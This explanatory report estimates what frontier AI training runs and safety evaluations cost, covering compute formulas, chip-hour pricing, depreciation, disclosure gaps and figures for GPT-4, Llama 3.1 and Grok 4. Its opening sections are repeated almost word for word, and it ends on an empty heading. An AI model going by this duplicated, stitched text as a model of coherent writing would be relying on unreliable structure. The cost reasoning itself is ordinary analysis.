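# Estimating frontier AI training and safety-evaluation costs when firms withhold data

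## What is being estimated and what developers leave out

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Building one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a large research staff. The developer also tests whether the model is dangerous, for instance whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Companies rarely publish what building or testing costs, so outsiders estimate it. Two estimates of the same model's "training cost" can differ by a factor of twenty even when neither is wrong, because people use the term for several different quantities.

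### How training uses computing

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. Software compares each prediction with the actual token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training compute is the total number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

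For pre-training there is a good rule of thumb. Each parameter costs about two FLOP per token for the prediction and about four more for the correction, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In 2024, Meta published the parameter count, token count and training compute for its largest Llama 3.1 model. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported, though Meta may well have used the same rule. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters, and the rule counts only those active parameters.

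Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September 2026 flagship, describes models learning this way to reason at length before answering and to recognise their own mistakes. Both the attempts and the corrections use computing power, and there may be many attempts per task. The tokens the model writes during those attempts are not part of the pre-training text, so applying the rule of six to the size of that text leaves them out.

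Using other models in training also adds to the cost. OpenAI generated some of Astra's training data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described Astra as its first model trained with significant supervision from other models. Whether the compute those other models used counts as Astra's training compute is a matter of convention.

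### From arithmetic to chip time

Developers buy or rent chips, not FLOP. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. Chips differ greatly in speed, so a count of GPU-hours means little without the chip type. To add up different types of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak 8-bit speed.

No chip runs at its peak for long. It waits for data from memory and from other chips, and it stops when hardware fails. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. With it, FLOP convert into chip time:

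GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens of text would take about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the rule of six. On chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, that would require about 17.5 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 73 days. At 30% utilisation, the same chips would need 97 days.

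### Three prices for the same run

Suppose the company bought those 10,000 chips new for $40,000 each, including a share of the servers and network. This example excludes electricity and staff.

The cash cost is $400 million, which the company had to pay before the run could start. The rental cost is GPU-hours multiplied by a cloud price per hour, which comes to $35 million at $2 an hour. The amortised cost covers only the share of the hardware's useful life that the run used. If the chips last five years, a 73-day run uses one twenty-fifth of that life, so the amortised cost is $16 million.

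Even the amortised figure depends on how the hardware is depreciated. The most detailed public study of these costs is *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the computing behind AI. It assumes that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, or about 28% in the first year. Under its formula, the invented run would cost about $26 million instead of $16 million.

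Cost estimates for the same model can differ widely depending on what they count. Cottier and colleagues put the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, but estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Across the models they studied, estimates based on cloud prices were on average about twice as large as amortised ones. They expect cloud prices to overstate the cost, because the big developers own their chips or have private rental deals. They recommend amortised cost for questions about the economics of building and running models over time, and purchase cost for questions about who can afford to enter the field.

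### Costs outside the final run

The final training run is the run, or chain of runs, that produced the released model. Before that, the company runs experiments, has runs that fail, and sometimes trains whole models that it discards. R&D compute includes all of this and the final run, and excludes only the computing that serves customers. Cottier and colleagues estimated R&D compute at 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with 90% confidence. They based the range on evidence about GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, all from 2022 or earlier, and about Meta's AI infrastructure. I would not rely heavily on this range for a 2026 model, given how much reinforcement learning developers have added since.

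## What is being estimated and what developers leave out

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Building one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a large research staff. Developers also test whether a model is dangerous, for instance whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Companies rarely publish what they spend on building or testing a model, so outsiders estimate it. Two estimates of the cost to "train" the same model can differ by a factor of twenty without either being wrong, because people use the word for several different quantities.

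### How training uses computing

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. Software compares each prediction with the actual token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training compute is the total number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

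For pre-training there is a good rule of thumb. Each parameter costs about two FLOP per token for the prediction and about four more for the correction, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In 2024, Meta published the parameter count, training token count and total compute for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Under the rule, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's reported total, though Meta may well have used the same rule. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those active parameters.

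Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September 2026 flagship, describes models learning this way to reason at length before answering and to recognise their own mistakes. Both the attempts and the corrections use computing power, and the model may make many attempts at each task. The tokens it writes during those attempts are not part of the pre-training text, so applying the rule of six to the size of that text leaves them out.

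Using other models to train a new one also adds to its cost. OpenAI generated some of Astra's training data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company also said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. Whether the computing those other models required counts as Astra's training compute is a matter of convention.

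### From arithmetic to chip time

Developers buy or rent time on chips. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, and it means little without the chip type, since chips differ greatly in speed. To add up different types of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak 8-bit speed.

No chip runs at its peak for long. It waits for data from memory and from other chips, and it stops when hardware fails. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. With it, FLOP convert into chip time:

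GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens of text would take about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the rule of six. On chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, that is about 17.5 million GPU-hours, or 73 days on 10,000 chips. At 30% utilisation, the same run would take 97 days.

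### Three prices for the same run

Suppose the company bought those 10,000 chips new for $40,000 each, including a share of the servers and network. This example leaves out electricity and staff costs.

The cash cost is the price of the hardware, $400 million. The rental cost is GPU-hours multiplied by a cloud price per hour, which comes to $35 million at $2 an hour. The amortised cost is the hardware price multiplied by the fraction of the hardware's useful life that the run used. If the chips last five years, a 73-day run uses one twenty-fifth of that life, so the amortised cost is $16 million.

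Even the amortised figure depends on an accounting choice. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) is a detailed public study of these costs by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI. They assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, which means a loss of about 28% in the first year. By their formula, the invented run would cost about $26 million.

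Estimates for real models differ just as widely. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, and that the hardware it ran on cost $800 million to buy. Across the models they studied, estimates based on cloud prices were on average about twice as large as amortised ones. They expect cloud prices to overstate the cost, because the big developers mostly own their chips or have private rental deals. They think amortised cost suits questions about the economics of building and running models over time, and purchase cost suits questions about who can afford to enter the field.

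### Costs outside the final run

The final training run is the run, or chain of runs, that produced the released model. R&D compute covers the final run together with experiments, failed runs and any models the company discarded, but excludes the compute used to serve customers. Cottier and colleagues estimated total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run (a 90% interval). They based this range on GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, all from 2022 or earlier, and on Meta's AI infrastructure, so the evidence for applying it to a 2026 model is thin. Their multiplier also includes fine-tuning, although post-training helps to produce the released model and on a plain reading belongs to the final run. Anyone who adds a separate sum for post-training and then applies the multiplier counts post-training twice.

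Discarded models make the boundary even harder to draw. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If GPT-6.2 builds on the parameters of GPT-6.1, the computing used for the shelved model counts as part of the new model's final run. If OpenAI went back to an earlier version, that computing is R&D and isn't counted toward any released model.

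Total development cost also includes research staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated this total for four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra). When they included shares granted to employees, research staff made up 29–49% of the amortised total, computing hardware 47–64%, and energy only 2–6%. A company's overall spending on computing is larger still. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a figure that covers the whole company rather than a single model.

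Safety-evaluation cost is what a developer spends on testing whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously. It includes the computing for rollouts (single attempts by the model at a test task), the staff who design and grade the tests, and any payments to outside testers. It cannot be worked out from an estimate of training cost. Cottier and colleagues, for example, used the same multiplier to cover evaluations of every kind, experiments and failed runs.

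Safety spending is also hard to separate from product spending. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The same test helps show whether Astra is dangerous. A company could count the cost of such a test as product research or as safety, and its safety budget would depend on that choice.

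### What developers publish

The data and training section of OpenAI's system card for Astra is three paragraphs long and contains no parameter count, chip count, duration or cost. The token figure comes from the *Public Summary*, a form that the EU's AI Act requires. The form offers three brackets for text, and OpenAI ticked the highest, "More than 10 trillion tokens". The same disclosure covers all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so OpenAI does not have to provide a new figure when it updates Astra. It lists 6 August 2026 as the latest date of data collection but does not include a start date for training.

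OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run yet, Axios reported. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, identified the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026). One sentence in that article gives the figure as 100,000 server racks, each of which would hold 72 GPUs, but the headline and a quotation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both give it as GPUs, which is surely right. The chip count is of little use for estimating cost without the length of the run. Every 30 days on 100,000 chips adds 72 million GPU-hours, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the run took one month or five.

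Anthropic discloses less about training. The training section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data, followed by pre-training and post-training, but gives no quantities. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who goes through these cards one by one, headed his entry on the new card's training section "The Usual Model Training Summary".

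On testing, both companies publish far more, but in the form of results and scattered counts. OpenAI ran one simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Anthropic tried Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios that tempted it to break out of a restricted environment, and on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Counts like these do not convert into money without the length of a rollout. At Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, 54,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each would cost $27,000, and rollouts of a million tokens each would cost $2.7 million. (OpenAI's own cost per token is presumably lower than what it charges.)

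The table compares these two developers with Google, DeepSeek and Meta, whose entries rely on older documents: Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek's technical report on V3, and Meta's paper and model card for Llama 3. Each of these three firms may have changed what it discloses since then. DeepSeek and Meta released these models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and count them.

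| Developer and model | Parameters | Text tokens | Chips | Duration | Cost | Safety-evaluation runs and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | No figure | More than 10 trillion | More than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs (via the press) | No figure | No figure | Counts for some tests; no budget in the card's overview |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Sept 2026) | No figure in the card's training section | No figure in the same section | No figure in the same section | No figure in the same section | No figure in the same section | Most tests run in-house; no budget in the card's introduction |
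| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | No figure | No figure | Google's own TPU chips, number withheld | No figure | No figure | No budget |
| DeepSeek, V3 (Dec 2024) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | 2.8 million GPU-hours | $5.6 million, at an assumed rental price | No budget |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | Up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 | 30.8 million GPU-hours | No figure | No budget |

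An outsider can carry out every step of the invented example above with the DeepSeek or Meta row, but can't get past the first line with the OpenAI row because it lacks a parameter count.

### Reasons for withholding, and who wants the numbers

OpenAI was more explicit in 2023 about what it withheld. Its GPT-4 technical report listed the omissions, including model size, hardware, training compute and training method, and attributed them to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The training section of the Astra card neither lists its omissions nor explains them, and the only explanation in Anthropic's corresponding section is the word "proprietary".

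Competition is the more convincing of the two reasons. A rival who knows how much computing went into a model can compare that with the model's abilities to judge how efficient the developer's methods are. Safety is a good reason to withhold details of a training method, which could help others build a dangerous system, but a much weaker reason to withhold the total cost in dollars. Neither reason obviously justifies withholding the budget for safety tests. Developers also choose to disclose figures that make good publicity, as when OpenAI and the company that sold it the chips both announced a record number of GPUs.

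Forecasters want these figures so they can project how much the next models will cost. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate that would bring it to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also cite a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a single run would already cost close to that much in 2024, and they take him to mean amortised cost. If he meant the cost of buying the chips, his claim does not conflict with their trend, since they estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 had already cost $800 million.

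Regulators need to know training compute because some laws use it as a threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Competitors want to know what it would take to catch up. For investors, cost became a pressing question in November 2026, when Anthropic began marketing its shares to the public, according to Anthropic's *Announcements* page. Buyers of those shares have to judge whether revenue from one model can pay for the next, so they need the total development cost, including failed runs and staff.

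## Adding up the cost of a training run from its parts

Most estimates of training cost start with an amount of work, in FLOP or in chip-hours, and then put a price on it. An analyst who knows the model and its data can get the FLOP from the rule of six (6 × active parameters × tokens). An analyst who knows the machines can get it from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

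When a developer publishes enough for both routes, analysts can check one result against the other. If it publishes too little for either, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. This method is rough because a developer with unusually efficient training would appear to have used more compute than it did.

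### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two FLOP per parameter. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can generate text, counts these operations for Llama 3 layer by layer, with a factor of two in every term that involves parameters.

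The correction takes twice as much computation as the prediction because it requires two calculations. The software calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, so that it can adjust the parameter, and how much each incoming number contributed, so that it can pass the error back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, as the prediction does, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per parameter.

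Published totals for older models closely match the rule. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, while the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³. For DeepMind's Gopher, the published and calculated totals agree to three digits. These matches are weak evidence for the rule because whoever compiled the totals probably used it. NVIDIA's performance notes provide a better test. They list Llama 3.1 405B at 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per training sequence, which is 9% more than the rule gives for a sequence of 8,192 tokens.

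Most of that 9% is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context. These comparisons use no parameters, so the rule leaves them out, and the computation they need per token grows with the length of the context. With Llama's published dimensions, comparing every token with every other adds about 8% to the rule's total at 8,192 tokens and about 134% at 131,072 tokens. A model only needs to compare each token with earlier ones, so software that skips the rest halves both figures. Meta trained on long sequences for only about 800 billion of Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, and attention in that stage added at most 7% to the computation for the whole run. The omission would matter much more for a model trained mostly on long documents or long chains of reasoning.

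The rule also ignores recomputation. Correcting the parameters requires the intermediate results of the prediction, which take up a lot of memory. Some developers discard them and calculate them again, at a cost of two more FLOP per parameter per token. This is the likely reason for the eight in a formula that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes from Megatron-LM, a widely used piece of training software:

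training time ≈ 8 × tokens × parameters ÷ (chips × achieved FLOP per second)

The chips do the extra work of recomputation, but utilisation as defined here excludes it. An analyst who assumes that a speed excludes this work, when it includes full recomputation, will overestimate training compute by a third.

Reinforcement learning causes a larger problem, because most of the tokens it involves never appear in a dataset. Meta used a simple related method, rejection sampling, for Llama 3. The model writes several answers to a question, a second model scores them, and training continues on the best. Suppose the model writes ten answers and the scoring model is the same size. Each token kept for training then takes 20 FLOP per parameter to write, 20 to score and 6 to learn from, or 46 in total instead of 6. Chips also tend to be inefficient at writing text, because they have to fetch parameters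 from memory again for each new token, so chip-hours rise faster than FLOP. Developers of today's reasoning models do far more of this kind of training than Meta did in 2024, and they don't publish how many tokens it takes.

Finally, the parameter count has to be the active one. For DeepSeek's V3, using the total instead would overstate training compute eighteenfold.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both routes

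Llama 3.1 405B is an old model, but Meta disclosed enough about it to try both methods. The parameter count is easy to verify. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 126 layers and their dimensions, which work out to 3.19 billion parameters per layer. Two vocabulary tables, one for input tokens and one for output tokens, add 2.1 billion each, bringing the total to 405.8 billion.

The token count is harder for outsiders to check. It is consistent with Meta's stated budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but both figures come from Meta.

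Meta's model card, which also appears on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model and 39.3 million for the family of three. Dividing 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 30.84 million hours gives 342 trillion FLOP per second per chip. The H100's peak at 16-bit precision, the precision for which Meta reports utilisation, is 989 trillion FLOP per second, so the implied utilisation is about 34.5%.

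It is easy to use the family's 39.3 million hours by mistake, which gives 27%, or the chip's 8-bit peak, which gives 17%. The 8-bit peak is twice as high and is the basis for H100-equivalents.

Meta reported utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% in the long-context stage. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and the 41% utilisation would have estimated 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18% above Meta's figure.

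Stoppages explain part of the gap. Meta's utilisation figures describe particular configurations while training was running, but a count of chip-hours normally includes time when the chips were idle. Over one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected, most of them caused by faulty hardware. It still reported "higher than 90% effective training time". If that share were exactly 90%, including the stoppages would reduce a utilisation of 41% to 37%.

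Attention could explain the rest of the gap, because Meta probably counted it in its utilisation figures and the rule of six leaves it out. If Meta hadn't counted it, the 38% it reports for 131,072-token sequences would mean that the chips were running at about 64% of peak, far above any other stage. (Meta also blocked attention between separate documents in the same sequence, which weakens this argument somewhat.) Adjusting for Nvidia's 9% turns Meta's 41% into 37.6%, and an effective training time of 92% would then close the gap. Other explanations are possible. For example, it is unclear from the model card whether its hours include post-training.

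Meta published every input, so a difference of a fifth between the two routes is about the smallest analysts can expect. For most models utilisation is unknown, and analysts have to assume a value or predict one with a training simulator.

### Putting a price on the hours

Cottier and colleagues calculated their price per chip-hour starting from the cost of the hardware. They began with Epoch's database of 796 notable models and kept 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released, the latest from the end of 2023. They also collected 142 hardware prices, 52 for buying and 90 for renting.

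The Nvidia A100, the chip associated with GPT-4, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Complete eight-chip A100 servers cost 1.66 times as much as the eight chips alone. The ratio was 1.54 and 1.69 for two other Nvidia chips, and the estimates use the average, 1.64, for chips whose server price was unavailable. Cables and switches between servers make up about 19% of the price of a cluster, which multiplies the cost by another 1.23. An A100 in a working cluster therefore cost about $30,600, or about twice the price of the chip alone.

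The next step is to charge the run for the value that the hardware lost:

value at start = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

amortised cost = value at start × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

The 0.14 is the yearly growth, in powers of ten, of the computing that newer chips offer per dollar. Multiplying it by the natural logarithm of ten gives 0.32, the yearly rate at which value is lost at the start of the run. The loss over a full year is 28% rather than 32%, because the rate applies to a shrinking value. The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

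These formulas can be used to work backwards from their figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. If the run began in May, it started about 21 months after Cottier and colleagues assume buyers could get A100s, and the chips were by then worth 57% of their purchase cost, or $17,400 each. That gives a charge of $0.64 per chip-hour. The $40 million estimate, less the average 9% for energy, corresponds to about 57 million chip-hours, and the $800 million purchase cost corresponds to about 26,000 chips. Together they imply a run of three months. The purchase cost is twenty times the estimate because the estimate covers only three months' use of chips that had already lost much of their value.

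Changing the depreciation rate makes little difference. Over the range Cottier and colleagues consider plausible (0.10 to 0.18), costs fall by 15% or rise by 10% on average. Faster depreciation uses up more of the hardware's value during the run but also leaves it worth less when the run begins, so the two effects partly cancel.

Google's chips, called TPUs, are harder to price because Google rents them out but has never sold them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that making a TPU v4 costs about $2,200 and that an Nvidia-style chip of equal performance costs about $12,100. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200, to calculate their figures for Google's models.

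To estimate the cost of energy, they multiply the server's rated power by the share it typically draws (75% for Nvidia chips), an overhead for cooling and power distribution (1.1 for the largest operators, 1.25 for others), the number of hours and the industrial electricity price. On average across their models, chips make up 44% of the cost of a final run, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%.

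The rental variant instead multiplies chip-hours by a cloud price. Cottier and colleagues use the price for a three-year commitment, even for runs that took a few months, because the quotes they requested from cloud companies were well below list prices.

The staff estimate has the weakest evidence behind it. They counted the contributors named in each model's paper (284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra), guessed how much of their time each spent on the project (a median of 20% for most models), and multiplied by typical pay (a median of $330,000 a year including equity). By this method, staff make up 29–49% of development cost, but the result depends heavily on how many people a company credits. They suspect that Gemini's 49% is too high for this reason. Without equity, the range falls to 19–33%.

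The cost model can be checked against two open AI models from 2022 whose training costs are known. BLOOM, from an international research project, cost about $1.2 million, based on its share of the project's energy and budget. The amortised estimate was $0.8 million and the rental estimate was $2.0 million. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The amortised estimate was $0.7 million and the rental estimate was $1.5 million. The amortised estimate was too low in both cases. Neither case tests the amortised method on a frontier company using its own hardware, and both training runs were tiny by today's standards.

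The growth rate is more robust than any single cost estimate, since an error that affects every model equally leaves the trend unchanged. The first version of *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs grew 2.4 times a year across 45 models, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The revised version found the same rate across 41 models, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Hardware's share of development cost changed slightly, from 47–67% to 47–64%, and the other shares stayed the same. Estimates based on rental prices grow 2.5 times a year. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate of amortised cost to about 3 times a year, so the uncertain cost of Google's chips affects the trend as well.

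Small differences in the growth rate change the forecast a lot. The projected cost at the start of 2027 is about $1 billion with the central estimate of the rate, but ranges from about $560 million to $2.3 billion across its 90% interval.

### The cost of a whole data centre

Cottier and colleagues leave out the building and the cost of borrowing money for the hardware. In May 2026, Epoch AI published a fuller breakdown for a hypothetical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment. It would cost $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership.

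Epoch AI converts most purchases into equal yearly payments that cover the price and a return on the capital, so that it can add them to running costs. The yearly payment is 24% of the price for servers and networks and 13% for buildings. The total is $8.5 billion a year, including land, taxes, maintenance and water. Electricity, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, makes up roughly $590 million of that, or 7%.

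The total depends far more on how long the computing equipment is assumed to last than on the electricity price. Assuming a three-year life raises the total to about $13 billion a year, and assuming seven years lowers it to about $7 billion. Depreciation mattered less in the calculation for GPT-4 because those chips were already old when the run began.

Epoch's model assumes Nvidia GB200 racks, the same Grace Blackwell generation that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. A rack holds 72 chips and draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would power about 550,000 chips. Each chip would cost about $1.75 per hour, or between $1.44 and $2.68 depending on how long the hardware lasts. At $1.75, running Astra's 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $126 million. The total also depends on how many months the run lasted, which is still unknown.

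Costs per gigawatt also depend on whether the gigawatt measures server power or total facility power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which introduces a database of large sites, puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the facility's power. The $38 billion refers to computing equipment, so the comparable figure is $44 billion.

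### Estimates for models from 2025 and 2026

The largest training run with a detailed public estimate is Grok 4's. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what xAI disclosed about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up. Epoch priced those hours in two ways, at rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and by depreciation plus electricity, and both gave $490 million. Because both calculations use the same 246 million hours, their agreement confirms only that $2 an hour is a reasonable price. Epoch warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

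The check that worked for Llama gives a much higher utilisation for Grok 4. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training compute as about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Doing that in 246 million GPU-hours would require 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, compared with 34.5% for Llama. Perhaps xAI did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the peak is twice as high. If it didn't, the FLOP estimate is probably too high or the estimate of hours too low. At Llama's utilisation, the same FLOP would have taken about 406 million GPU-hours and cost about $810 million.

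Estimates of the run's emissions disagree by a similar factor. Epoch arrives at about 150,000 tons of CO₂ equivalent, while Stanford HAI reports 72,816.

The AI Index used to be the usual source for training costs. Its 2024 edition, which relied on Epoch's rental-price estimates, put GPT-4 at over $78 million, according to the chart site Voronoi. The 2025 edition put Gemini Ultra at $192 million, according to Visual Capitalist's *Charted*. That is more than six times the amortised cost of $30 million that Cottier and colleagues give. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference between what Google charges for its chips and what it pays to make them. The 2026 edition's chapter on research and development has no section on training costs, but it notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest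 models.

Withheld data also distort the trend. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the record for the most expensive run in Epoch's database and finds that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That would be growth of only about 2 times a year, at the bottom of the interval that Cottier and colleagues found. But the chart can't include models with no cost estimate. Grok 4 was above the 2.4-fold trend when it came out, and in July 2026 Epoch still listed it as the largest known run. The apparent slowdown since then may exist only because developers stopped publishing the figures needed to estimate the cost of larger runs.

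### What GPT-4 cost

GPT-4 has more published estimates than any other frontier model, and they range from $40 million to $800 million.

| What the figure covers | Cost of GPT-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Final run: hardware depreciation and energy | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Final run at cloud prices | Over $78 million | AI Index 2024, via Voronoi |
| Hardware depreciation over the whole of development | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
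| Unspecified | More than $100 million | Sam Altman, 2023 |
| Half the purchase price of the chips | $188 million | Objection to the forum estimate |
| Hardware purchase, staff and power | About $500 million | Forum estimate, 2023 |
| Purchase of the whole cluster | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

Asked at a public event whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was more than that. He didn't say what he was including. The estimates of $40 million and $78 million cover only the final run, so his answer need not contradict them. The $90 million estimate for hardware already includes experiments. Adding staff and energy would bring the total to roughly $140–190 million, if hardware made up 47–64% of it, as in the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied. Altman's remark is consistent with that range, but it gives only a minimum, so it is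 also consistent with the higher estimates.

The half-billion figure comes from an analysis on an online forum. Its author wanted to know how much a company needs to spend to create such a model, and so counted the full price of the hardware plus staff and power during development. A commenter objected that OpenAI didn't use up its chips on GPT-4. By that reasoning, if OpenAI bought 25,000 A100s for $375 million and kept them for 18 months, with six months of testing, three of training and nine of serving customers, only half the price, $188 million, would count toward GPT-4's cost.

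The author replied that the chips' resale value depends on whether AI models become profitable, which a company can't know when it orders them, but admitted being less sure of this choice than of any other. Another commenter pointed out that real companies never keep their chips fully in use, so the true cost is always higher than a simple share of the purchase price. I think the objection is right about what GPT-4 consumed, but the author's method is better for estimating how much capital a new competitor would need.

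Most of the spread in the table comes from different definitions of cost. Cottier and colleagues' $40 million, $90 million and $800 million all describe the same project with largely the same inputs. The forum estimate of roughly $500 million differs from the $800 million mainly because of missing data. Both imply roughly 25,000 chips at about $15,000 each, but the forum author assumed that chips make up 70% of the cost of a cluster, while Cottier and colleagues' multipliers imply 49%. That difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two estimates, and nobody outside the companies involved knows what the servers and network really cost.

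Agreeing on a definition would still leave a lot of uncertainty. For models trained on Nvidia-style chips, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times their amortised estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million. Purchase cost is less uncertain, at 0.5 to 2 times the estimate, because it doesn't depend on how long the run lasted. The published figures for the final run are closer together than these ranges suggest, partly because the $40 million and $78 million estimates both draw on Epoch's data. If Epoch's chip-hour count is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

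## Simulators of training runs and how accurate they are

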